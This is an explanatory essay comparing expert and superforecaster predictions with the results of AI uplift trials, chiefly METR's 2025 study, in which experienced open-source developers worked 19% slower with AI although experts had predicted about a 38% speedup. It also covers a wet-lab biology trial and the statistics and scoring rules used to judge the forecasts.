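# Predictions of how much AI would help, compared with what trials found

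## Uplift trials and why predictions are recorded before them

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much AI helps people with a task. Researchers allow AI for one group of people or one set of tasks, withhold it from another, and compare the results. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than without it. It can be zero, or negative if they do worse with AI. For a few of these trials, researchers also asked experts, skilled forecasters or the participants themselves to predict the result, and recorded the answers before those people knew the outcome. These records make it possible to check how well people judge the usefulness of AI.

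*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to the help AI might give people who want to do harm. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human involved. Of these, only RAND's definition covers both a programmer fixing a bug and a beginner trying to grow cells in a dish.

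### What randomization and a control group are for

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI coding tool saves time, so it compares employees who use the tool with those who don't. The users finish a typical job in four hours and the others in five. The tool may have cut the time by a fifth, or the people who chose to use it may already have been faster, in which case the same gap could appear even if the tool did nothing.

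Random assignment removes this problem. If a coin flip decides who may use AI, the two groups will be roughly equal in quickness, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Chance still leaves some imbalance, but it shrinks as the groups grow, and statisticians can estimate its likely size. Apart from that imbalance, any difference in results comes from the AI.

A trial can randomize either tasks or people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomized tasks, so that a developer could do some with AI and others without, and a fast developer would not skew the comparison by being in only one group. Randomizing tasks would work badly for beginners learning a laboratory technique, since somebody who has learned it with AI cannot learn it afresh without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance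 on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomized people instead.

The control group, made up of the people or tasks without AI, rarely goes without help altogether. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, control groups in safety tests usually keep basic internet access and lose only the AI tools. This baseline matters because a chatbot that seems impressive compared with no help at all may add little for people who already have a search engine and some instructional videos.

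A ban on AI in the control group is also hard to enforce. Patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the drug themselves, but participants in an AI trial can open a commercial chatbot in the evening, and a bonus for good results gives them a reason to. If AI helps at all, each lapse improves the control group's results and shrinks the measured difference. Hong and colleagues blocked language models both on the control group's laptops and on the network. Becker and colleagues let developers who were working without AI use search engines, although some search engines now have AI built in.

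Participants in the group with access to AI may use it but don't have to. Becker and colleagues told developers they could skip AI wherever they expected it to be useless. These trials therefore measure the effect of *access* to AI on people who decide for themselves when to use it, and anyone predicting the result has to predict both those decisions and the quality of the model.

Some researchers object to summarizing a trial's results in one number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that nobody has defined uplift well enough to measure it easily, and that a good study should take many measurements along the way and watch how people use the tool, instead of running a yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred. In that experiment, volunteers became badly confused when the AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which a success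 rate alone would not reveal. This seems like good advice for learning from a laboratory study, but checking a forecast requires an outcome that is defined in advance and expressed as a number, so most of the recorded predictions are about the headline figure.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

Much of the evidence on AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model working without a human user. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, consists of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Researchers can rerun a benchmark whenever a new model appears.

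Benchmark scores don't measure how well people do a task with a model's help. Hong and colleagues point out that biology benchmarks don't test the hands-on skill needed to make a written protocol work at the bench, or whether a beginner can get an expert-level answer out of a model and act on it over weeks of work. METR, the research organization that ran the coding trial, published an essay on the laboratory trial that describes the result of such a trial as the combined effect of the model's best capability and the participants' ability to use it.

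A trial can also understate how much the models would help practiced users, because, as the same essay warns, many participants may be slow to learn how to use them.

Until early 2025, models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, and a company could cite a low score as a reason to think its model posed little danger. Then models began to beat the experts, and a high score doesn't show how much a beginner would gain from using the model. Trials measure that gain directly, but they are slow enough that several new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was still running.

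### Why researchers write the forecast down first

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) observed in *Predicting Experimental Results* that economists constantly give advice based on guesses about what an experiment would find, but that hardly anyone records those guesses. Economists have since built a website to collect such forecasts, and DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) drew on forecasts for 100 research projects in *Forecasting Social Science*.

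The simplest reason to date a forecast is that people who know how something turned out tend to think they would have expected it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff had students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and give a probability for each of four outcomes. Some students got only the account. Others also got a sentence stating which outcome had happened. Fischhoff varied the outcome stated, so three of the four versions were false.

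Students who read only the account gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those also told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who read only the account. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised the average probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by about 11 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it, they still overestimated what they would have known.

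Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT's replication atlas lists three replications of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, of which one succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. A related 1977 study, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, looked at surprise at the results of experiments. Its only replication in the atlas succeeded, with 608 participants. The case for dated forecasts doesn't really depend on the psychology, because even a scientist with a perfect memory couldn't prove to a skeptic what she had expected without a dated record.

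Forecasts can also show why a finding of no effect matters. Journals are less likely to publish such findings, even when the work is rigorous. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) suggest comparing the result with the average expert prediction rather than with zero. If the experts expected a large effect, finding no measurable difference is new information. Uplift trials are an obvious place to do this, since they could find that AI made no difference, and that result is easy to dismiss.

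Forecasts help show how much a result should change people's opinions. A result that everyone predicted should change opinions little, but one that hardly anyone predicted should either change them or prompt people to look for a fault in the study. Deciding which response is right requires examthe study's design and preferably a replication, because the forecast alone can't settle it. *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, an article in The Conversation, mentions both possibilities. It also describes a study in which policymakers took in good news about a program more readily than bad news and ignored the uncertainty in the results.

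One safeguard is to ask people in advance how a trial's results would change their minds, which makes it harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome result later. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how Parry, Williams and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, did this for the laboratory trial. They asked forecasters what the trial would find and how different findings would change their estimates of the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak.

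Some questions have never been tested in a trial and perhaps cannot be. The METR essay gives the example of whether AI helps teams of experts to design new weapons. Such teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define, and the research is dangerous. Decisions on these questions have to rest on judgment. If a group of forecasters has predicted the results of past trials fairly accurately, there is some reason to listen to it on questions that no trial will answer. Without a record of predictions, people rely on titles and reputations, which may or may not indicate accuracy.

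For any of these purposes, the forecaster must not know the result, but can make the forecast after the trial starts. In the laboratory case, the Forecasting Research Institute heard about the experiment while it was under way and collected its forecasts before the results were in.

### Who predicts what

Outsiders can read a description of a trial's design, participants and tools, and predict the average result for the whole group. They may know a great deal about AI or the subject, but they have never met the participants and will not see them work.

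Participants can also forecast their own performance. A developer who expects a bug to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it knows the code and her own habits better than any outsider. Becker and colleagues collected these forecasts before the random draw, so that knowing whether she would have AI could not influence a developer's forecast. If researchers ask her again when the work is over, she gives an after-the-fact estimate, which can also be wrong.

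Experts who forecast when a model will reach a certain benchmark score are predicting the pace of the technology. Their forecasts involve no participants or control group, and the error is measured in months or years. An expert could get the date right and still badly misjudge how much the same model would help a user.

Superforecasters, one of two groups that appear repeatedly among the forecasters, are people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The term comes from geopolitical forecasting contests that the US intelligence community sponsored. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the winning strategy, which was to pick the top performers each year and put them together in elite teams. After the first year, these were the top 2%, according to the Association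 for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Their accuracy held up for two years in a row, which suggests they weren't merely lucky. However, they were forecasting world politics, and their accuracy may not carry over to cell culture.

Domain experts are people with professional knowledge of the trial's subject, such as virologists. But hardly anyone in 2025 had professional knowledge of what they were asked to predict, which was how well a beginner or an experienced programmer would do with a chatbot's help. Asking superforecasters and domain experts the same questions therefore also tests whether forecasting practice or subject knowledge matters more.

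There are three main cases in which both the predictions and the outcome are on record:

- In the coding trial, METR allowed experienced open-source developers to use AI on some of their tasks and not on others, while economists, machine-learning researchers and the developers themselves predicted how it would change the time the work took.
- In the laboratory trial, the nonprofit Active Site had beginners attempt tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, with or without AI, and superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many would succeed.
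- In the virology survey, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked biology and biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the VCT.

A forecast is an overestimate if AI helped less, or reached a level later, than the forecaster predicted, and an underestimate if the reverse happened. The question across the three cases is whether the errors share a direction. Averaging many forecasts tends to cancel out errors that go in both directions. It doesn't remove a shared bias, but anyone who knows about the bias can correct for it.

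The direction of the error also matters in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* links overestimates of AI to hasty deployment and overreliance, and underestimates to complacency and too little spending on safety. The same correction may not work for every kind of prediction, because a forecaster could overestimate how much AI helps people and underestimate how well it does on tests.

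## How a prediction is collected and compared with a result

Before METR asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result of its coding trial, it gave them an information sheet on how it had recruited the 16 developers, which software projects they worked on, what the AI tools could do and how the random draw worked. It also told them that the trial was still running and that nobody at METR knew the result. The sheet understated the share of developers who had already used Cursor, the AI code editor that METR supplied. It gave 25%, but the final figure from Becker and colleagues was 44%. If this mistake affected the forecasts, it probably lowered the predicted benefit, because forecasters who think people get more out of a familiar tool would have predicted more had they seen the correct figure.

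The question also has to specify the quantity to predict. METR asked the experts to predict the average time a task takes without AI divided by the average time with it. An answer of 2 means AI halves the time, 1 means no change, and 0.5 means tasks take twice as long with AI. For the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked what percentage of beginners would complete all three core tasks with AI and what percentage would do so without it.

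METR's experts each gave a single number, which doesn't show how sure they were. Two people can both answer 1.5 even though a result of 1.0 would astonish one and only mildly surprise the other. A range forecast records this difference. The forecaster writes down a value that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling at or below, then does the same for 50% and 75%, and sometimes for 5% and 95%.

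A more common method is to divide the possible results into bins and ask for a probability for each. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on 1,147 people recruited online, to see whether those who did well in one survey would do well in a later one. The correlation between accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for range forecasts and 0.26 for bins, so range forecasts seem better for identifying skilled forecasters. But some people found range forecasts confusing and gave values that went down as the percentages went up.

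### METR's payment rule

METR paid its experts for accuracy. It offered most of them up to $50 and about a third of them up to $100. With the $50 maximum, the payment was

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true − guess)²)),

where "true" is the ratio that the trial measured and "guess" is the expert's answer. METR found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is a ratio of about 0.84. A guess of 1.6 misses that by 0.76. The square of 0.76 is about 0.58, which leaves 0.42 of the $50, or about $21. A guess of 1.0, meaning no effect, earns about $49. A guess of 2.0 misses by 1.16, and without the "max(0, …)" the expert would owe METR about $17. With it, the expert gets nothing.

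METR's payment formula has a floor at zero so that volunteers never owe money, but the floor can change which answer pays best. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting what she really believes. For a forecaster who gives a single number, METR's formula without the floor would pay best, on average, for the mean of the results she considers possible, but with the floor a different number may pay more.

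A hypothetical forecaster sees a 70% chance that the ratio will be 1.2 and a 30% chance that it will be 3.0, so her average expectation is 1.74. Without the floor, answering 1.74 would earn her about $16 on average. Answering 1.2 would earn only $1.40 on average, because she would owe $112 if the ratio turned out to be 3.0. With the floor, she would owe nothing in that case. Answering 1.2 would then earn $50 seven times out of ten, or $35 on average, while answering 1.74 would earn about $25, so she would do best to name the likelier result and ignore the other one.

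Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is improper and say they chose it for simplicity. It probably distorted the forecasts little. The floor matters only to people who think the result could land more than 1 away from their guess, so someone who answered 1.5 and ruled out anything above 2.5 had no reason to misreport her estimate. For the others, the remote possibility is usually a huge speedup, because the ratio has no upper limit and can't go below zero. They can expect to earn more by leaving that possibility out, which lowers their guesses, so the rule is unlikely to explain forecasts that were too high.

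### Ratios, percentages and averages

METR collected ratios but published percentage changes in time. The percentage change is 1 divided by the ratio, minus 1. With a ratio of 1.6, a task takes 1/1.6 = 0.625 of its former time, a fall of 37.5%. A ratio of 2 is a fall of 50%, and 0.84 is a rise of 19%. METR's information sheet called a ratio of 2 a "100% speedup" because developers would work twice as fast, but on the scale of the published results the same ratio is a 50% speedup.

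The conversion is also uneven. Going from a ratio of 1 to 2 saves half the original time, while going from 2 to 3 saves only another sixth. For this reason the average prediction of a group depends on whether the researchers average before or after converting. Suppose five forecasters give these answers:

| | Ratio (time without AI ÷ time with AI) | Fall in time |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1.1 | 9% |
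| Forecaster B | 1.2 | 17% |
| Forecaster C | 1.3 | 23% |
| Forecaster D | 1.4 | 29% |
| Forecaster E | 5.0 | 80% |
| Median | 1.3 | 23% |
| Mean | 2.0 | 31% |

The mean ratio is 2.0, which converts to a 50% fall in time, but the mean of the five converted answers is 31%. Converting before averaging gives a smaller predicted saving unless all the forecasters agree. The median is 23% either way, because forecaster C is in the middle on both scales. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that this panel expected AI to cut the time by 23%, 31% or 50%.

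The same problem arises with a single person's prediction. Someone who thinks ratios of 1 and 3 are equally likely should answer with their average, 2, which a researcher would convert to a fall of 50%. But those two ratios correspond to falls of zero and 67%, which average 33%. Becker and colleagues note that, for this reason, a belief about one ratio needn't match a belief about its inverse.

Forecaster E alone raises the mean ratio from 1.25 to 2.0 but affects the median no more than any other forecaster does. Which average is better depends on whether people with extreme views tend to be right. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the two on questions about world politics, using the first thirty forecasts on each question, and the median was generally more accurate. METR's headline figures for its experts are means, while Parry and colleagues reported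 medians, so a comparison of the two panels has to allow for this difference.

When forecasters each predict one success rate without AI and another with it, the difference between the two medians can misrepresent the gain they expected. Suppose one person predicts 5% without AI and 30% with it, a second predicts 10% for both, and a third predicts 20% and 25%. The medians are 10% without AI and 25% with it, a difference of 15 percentage points, but the individual predicted gains are 25, 0 and 5 points, with a median of 5.

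Each developer forecast how long every task would take with AI and without it. METR combined these forecasts across tasks and developers by comparing average times, which gives long tasks more weight than averaging the percentage savings would. For example, if AI is expected to cut a 10-minute task to 5 minutes and leave a 100-minute task unchanged, the average saving per task is 25%, but the total time falls only from 110 minutes to 105, or about 5%. Comparing average times seems right for measuring how much working time AI saves.

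### Scoring a range

METR's formula can't score a range forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the s-score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and rises as the forecast gets worse. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the s-score as a strictly proper rule based on the distance between each of the forecaster's values and the result.

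The s-score is the average of the weighted distances between the result and the values a forecaster gives for 25%, 50% and 75%. For the 25% value, each point of error is multiplied by 0.75 if the value is too high and by 0.25 if it is too low. For the 75% value, these weights are reversed. For the 50% value, the weight is 0.5 in either direction.

The weights are unequal so that forecasters score best on average when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the result will be below 10%. If she raises her 25% value slightly above 10%, her penalty falls by 0.25 per point in the three cases out of four where the result is higher, and rises by 0.75 per point in the remaining case. These changes cancel on average, but if she moves further, her average penalty rises. Other scores may not have this property. *Evaluating quantile assessments* (2009)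 shows that rules designed for probabilities give people the wrong incentives when researchers apply them to ranges.

A narrow range gets a better (lower) score than a wide one when it is near the result, and a worse score when it is far away. Suppose a cautious forecaster predicts a success rate of 10%, 20% and 30% for her three values, and a confident one predicts 18%, 20% and 22%. If the result is 20%, the cautious forecaster scores 1.7 and the confident one 0.3. If the result is 5%, the cautious forecaster's values are too high by 5, 15 and 25 points. The penalties for these errors are 3.75, 7.5 and 6.25, so her score is their average, 5.8, while the confident forecaster scores 7.2.

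An s-score is in the units of the question, so an error of 5 could mean five percentage points on one question and five months on another, and the two can't meaningfully be added. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* avoids this problem by ranking the forecasters on each question and averaging the ranks. A good rank shows only that a person did better than the others, so even the top forecaster may be badly wrong. Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents by s-scores across 12 questions to pick out the most accurate 20%, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary.

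### A wrong forecast or a noisy trial

A forecast can miss a trial's result because the forecaster misjudged the AI, or because chance pushed the measurement away from the true value. Suppose 80 beginners attempt a task, and the true success rate for people like them is 10%. In about 95% of such trials, between 3 and 13 would succeed, giving a measured rate between about 4% and 16%. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate would look wrong most of the time. METR asked its experts to predict the figure that the trial would report and paid them on that basis, so chance could affect their pay.

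To allow for chance, researchers can compare the forecast with the trial's 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the forecast is outside the interval, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the forecast was probably wrong. If it is inside, the trial can't show that the forecast was wrong, even if the forecast is far from the measured result.

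Imagine a forecast that AI will cut the time for a task by 30%, and two trials that both measure no change at all. A large trial has an interval from a 10% fall to an 11% rise, and contradicts the forecast. A small one has an interval from a 40% fall to a 67% rise. Its headline would be the same, "no effect found", but a true fall of 30% fits its data perfectly well. (The intervals are uneven around zero because researchers often calculate them on a logarithmic scale and then convert the two ends to percentages, as Becker and colleagues did. This is safe for the ends of an interval, as it is for a median, because the conversion keeps values in order.)

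This test is easy to pass if the interval is wide, since forecasts of a large benefit, no benefit and moderate harm may all fall inside it. The interval also accounts only for random error. If a trial has another fault, such as secret use of AI in the control group, making the trial very large will only give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Percentage points and risk ratios

When a trial measures success rates, how well a prediction matches the result can depend on whether the effect of AI is expressed as a percentage-point difference or a risk ratio. The difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, and the risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

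Suppose a forecaster predicts that 20% of beginners will succeed without AI and 30% with it, a difference of 10 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.5. The trial has 200 people in each group. The task turns out to be much harder than she thought, and 8 people (4%) succeed without AI and 12 (6%) with it.

| | Forecast | Measured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 10 | 2 | −2.3 to 6.3 |
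| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 to 3.6 |

The predicted difference of 10 percentage points is wrong, since it falls well outside the interval, but the predicted risk ratio is exactly right. The forecaster misjudged how hard the task was for everyone, which inflated her predicted difference, yet she correctly predicted how much AI multiplies the chance of success. Her error matters for estimating how many more people could do the task. Anyone judging whether she understands what AI adds should also look at the ratio, and preferably at her forecast for the control group.

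Predictions of the ratio are easier to match here, though, because when few people succeed, one or two successes more or less can change the ratio a lot, and its interval becomes very wide. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues got an interval for the risk ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

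## What economists and machine-learning researchers predicted for the 2025 coding trial

METR ran its coding trial from February to June 2025 with 16 programmers who work on well-known open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. According to Becker and colleagues, the programmers had on average worked on their project for five years and contributed about 1,500 changes to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

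### How the trial measured time

Each developer listed jobs that the project needed anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split the larger ones into tasks of two hours or less where possible. METR randomly assigned each task to the AI group or the control group only after the developer had listed it and forecast its time, so developers defined their tasks without knowing whether they would have AI help. They completed 246 tasks, 136 in the AI group and 110 in the control group.

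Developers could use any AI tool they liked on the tasks that allowed AI. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were close to the best available at the time. METR gave them a subscription if they didn't have one and taught them the basics on a half-hour call. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. They reported how long they actively worked on each task, including any corrections after a colleague reviewed the code, and they usually recorded their screens.

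By chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. Before the draw, developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the control group. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI, but part of that gap came from the harder tasks. To remove it, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error,

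where "AI" is 1 for a task with AI and 0 for a task without it. The term with δ accounts for how long the developer expected the task to take, so β measures the difference between tasks that looked equally long in advance. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. This came to a rise of 19%, and METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as a rise of 2% to 39%. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

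Other reasonable ways of calculating the slowdown give similar results. Leaving out 25 early tasks, which METR had randomized differently, gives a slowdown of 20%. Because developers might have misreported their hours, Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings. That gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from the developers' own figures for the same tasks.

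### The forecasts

METR collected forecasts from 34 economists, mostly academics and doctoral students at leading departments, and from 54 machine-learning researchers at AI companies and universities. Becker and colleagues converted the answers to percentage changes in time:

| | Economists | Machine-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 34 | 54 |
| Largest predicted fall | 80.0% | 88.9% |
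| A quarter predicted a fall of at least | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| Median | 37.5% fall | 33.3% fall |
| Three quarters predicted a fall of at least | 26.3% | 20.2% |
| Mean | 38.7% fall | 38.0% fall |
| Forecast least favorable to AI | 81.8% rise | no change |

On average, both the economists and the machine-learning researchers expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take about 61 or 62 minutes with it. At the rate measured in the trial, it would take 119 minutes, nearly twice as long as predicted.

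No machine-learning researcher predicted a slowdown. All 54 of their forecasts fall outside the trial's confidence interval, which starts at a 2% increase in completion time. The least optimistic forecast, no change, is only just outside it.

At least one economist predicted a slowdown, answering 0.55 on METR's scale (time without AI divided by time with it), which means tasks would take 81.8% longer with AI. The economist may have inverted the ratio by mistake, intending to predict that tasks would take 0.55 of their former time, a fall of 45%. But METR's instructions included worked examples to prevent this mistake, so the economist may really have expected a slowdown that large. Without this answer, the economists' mean forecast would have been a fall of about 42% in task time.

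The two groups presumably had different reasons for their forecasts, since economists know more about productivity and machine-learning researchers know more about the models. Neither kind of knowledge seems to have helped. The people running the trial predicted the result no better. In the Complex Systems podcast interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker said he had shared the experts' expectations. The team found the first data hard to believe and watched many hours of recordings to look for a fault in the experiment.

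### What the experts had to go on

METR's information sheet listed each project's age, lines of code and number of contributors, so the experts could see that most of the codebases were old and large. The sheet described the developers as experienced contributors but didn't mention that they had worked on their projects for an average of five years. It called the experiment an "AI speedup study", which may have encouraged some people to predict a speedup, but in one of its worked examples AI doubled the time taken.

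The experts could also draw on earlier studies of AI and programming, all of which had found benefits. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with AI finished a task 56% faster. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a speedup of 21%, and Weber and colleagues (2024) found that programmers with AI met 65% more of the requirements. In all three studies, the researchers made up the tasks. Peng and colleagues, for example, asked for a very basic web server in JavaScript that had to pass automated tests. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most professional programming, and that the models' training data probably included a lot of similar code.

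The average forecasts of 38% and 39% are almost exactly halfway between the speedups of 21% and 56% in the two timed experiments. This could be a coincidence, because Becker and colleagues don't report how the experts reached their forecasts. But someone who knew both results and expected the next trial to be similar would have predicted roughly the same speedup.

Three field studies of real work had measured output instead of time. Becker and colleagues give the gains as 14% to 51% in their text, but as 26%, 37% and 55% in their comparison table. Output gains of 14% to 55% are equivalent to time savings of about 12% to 35% when converted in the same way as METR's ratios. The average expert predicted a bigger saving than any of the field studies implied, even though the tasks in those studies were much closer to those in METR's trial.

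Output is also a doubtful measure of productivity. These studies counted lines of code, saved changes or "pull requests", which are proposals to add work to a project. AI can raise these counts without helping programmers get more done, if it writes wordier code or programmers split the same work into more pieces. Newman (2025) adds in *Not So Fast* that in the study with the 26% gain, developers defined their tasks after they knew whether they would have AI.

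An expert who knew these studies had good reason to predict a larger benefit than they had found, because most of the studies had used models weaker than GPT-4 and the tools were much better by 2025. There was also good reason to predict a smaller benefit, because earlier research, in programming and other work, tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers more, and METR had deliberately recruited very experienced developers. Becker and colleagues class the participants in all three field studies as experienced and familiar with their code, but Newman describes those in the 26% study as less experienced than METR's developers. It's hard to know how to weigh a better model against a more expert user, since no earlier study had combined a recent model, real tasks, developers who knew the code and a measure fixed in advance.

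The developers in this trial didn't notice that AI was slowing them down. They expected it to save them time, and at the end they still believed that it had. This weakens another argument a forecaster could have made, that a slowdown was close to impossible because the developers were free to ignore AI whenever it was useless. That argument assumes that people notice when a tool is slowing them down.

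Given this evidence, it was reasonable to predict a speedup, and nothing published at the time pointed to a slowdown. A prediction of 10% or 20% would have been easier to defend than one of nearly 40%, because the field studies suggested smaller savings and the developers were unusually expert. The experts gave only single numbers, so their answers don't show whether they were also overconfident.

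### Why earlier results were a poor guide

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. The evidence on the other ten was mixed or missing. The groups of tasks were small, so these findings are only suggestive. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, thinks no single cause explains the result.

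One of the five is how well the developers knew their work. For about half of the tasks, developers had rated in advance how familiar they were with that type of task and how much documentation they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on familiar tasks and on those they could do from memory. It could be very useful on unfamiliar ones. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. But people who have maintained the same code for five years rarely face unfamiliar tasks.

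The size and age of the projects also made things harder for the AI. Developers said it made strange edits in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo. Much of what they knew about a project was not written down. One explained that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions of the software, and that it was very hard to give a model this background.

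The AI's suggestions were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. METR paid people to go through the recordings about ten seconds at a time and label what the developers were doing. On tasks with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for it. They also had to write prompts, and they were idle somewhat more of the time.

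The fifth cause is the developers' own optimism, which probably led them to keep using AI on tasks where it was slowing them down.

An expert could have predicted some of this from the information sheet. It listed the projects' size and age, and anyone who had used these tools on a large program might have guessed that the tools would work poorly on these projects. But only the trial showed the acceptance rate and the hours spent on cleanup.

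The models' high benchmark scores also did little to help predict the trial's result. METR's own benchmarks rate a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. According to the conference organizer AI Engineer's account of a talk by Becker, these humans are experts who know little about the particular task, like a good engineer in the first week of a new job. A model could match such a person and still be of little use to someone who has maintained the code for years.

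Benchmarks also tend to have looser standards than these projects. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution to tasks from several of the projects. But it typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Many of these attempts would pass an automatic test of whether the code works, but a project reviewer would send them back.

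### Objections to the result

On average, the experts predicted that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 61 minutes with it. In the trial, such a task took 119 minutes. The forecast could still be correct if the trial was flawed, but the flaw would have to explain that whole difference. Most objections to the trial can't do that, even when they give good reason to doubt that the true effect was a 19% slowdown.

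Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the confidence interval starts at 2%, close to zero. METR's interval also treats the tasks as the sample, which suits the question of how AI affected these particular developers. A claim about experienced open-source developers in general must also allow for chance in who took part. Becker and colleagues tried several methods that do this. Most gave similar intervals, but one gave a somewhat wider interval, and even a slightly wider interval could include zero.

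AI may therefore have made no difference to such developers on average. A 39% fall is much harder to reconcile with the data, because on the logarithmic scale that METR used, the interval would have to be more than four times as wide to include it. Even an interval twice as wide, from a 13% fall to a 62% rise, would exclude at least three quarters of the forecasts in each group.

Critics have also objected that a developer's tasks can affect one another. Developers chose the order of their tasks and sometimes worked on several at once. If they did the tasks without AI first and left the others until they were tired, tiredness would make the tasks with AI take longer. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of this but acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Even so, for the experts' predictions to be right, tiredness would have to almost double the time a task takes, which is hard to believe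 of professionals doing tasks of about two hours.

Developers may also have done more work on the tasks with AI, such as adding features or handling more special cases. Of the objections, this one brings the result closest to the forecasts. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on tasks with AI. If that meant 47% more work, the time per unit of work would have been 1.19/1.47 = 0.81 of what it was without AI, a speedup of 19%. Even under this very generous assumption, the speedup would be only half of what the experts predicted.

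The assumption is also probably wrong. The 47% difference was not statistically significant, and some of the extra code may have been padding or the output of automatic tools. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, but they should have been slowed down more if this explanation were right. The researchers told Newman that they noticed at most a slight tendency toward more tests and comments when they read the code.

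Some developers may have accepted a slower pace because AI made the work easier. They were paid by the hour, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial. One said working with AI felt like less effort, although another noticed no difference. If so, AI had a benefit that the trial didn't measure. That benefit wouldn't make the experts' predictions more accurate, because METR had asked them about time.

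Taking part in an experiment on AI might also have tempted developers to use it too much. Newman reports that only 70 of the 246 tasks came from developers who said they had used AI as they normally would. The rest came from developers who said they were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible. The developers who used it normally were slowed down less, but they weren't sped up.

The most common objection is that the developers didn't know the tools well enough. More than half had never used Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison suggested on his blog that AI coding tools take much longer to master than people expect, and that the developers in the trial were still learning them. He noted that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had been faster with AI.

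Rush, speaking for Becker and colleagues, replied that some of the studies that found speedups had used people with no more experience of their tools than METR's developers had. Over 90% of METR's developers had already used language models, and before the results came out, most outside reviewers had thought that prompting skill was what mattered. Rush agreed that some skills could take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial couldn't detect.

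The data give little support to the learning explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI makes little difference. The evidence from the most experienced user has also weakened. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI. Counting both, the speedup for people with more than 50 hours of experience drops from about 25% to about zero.

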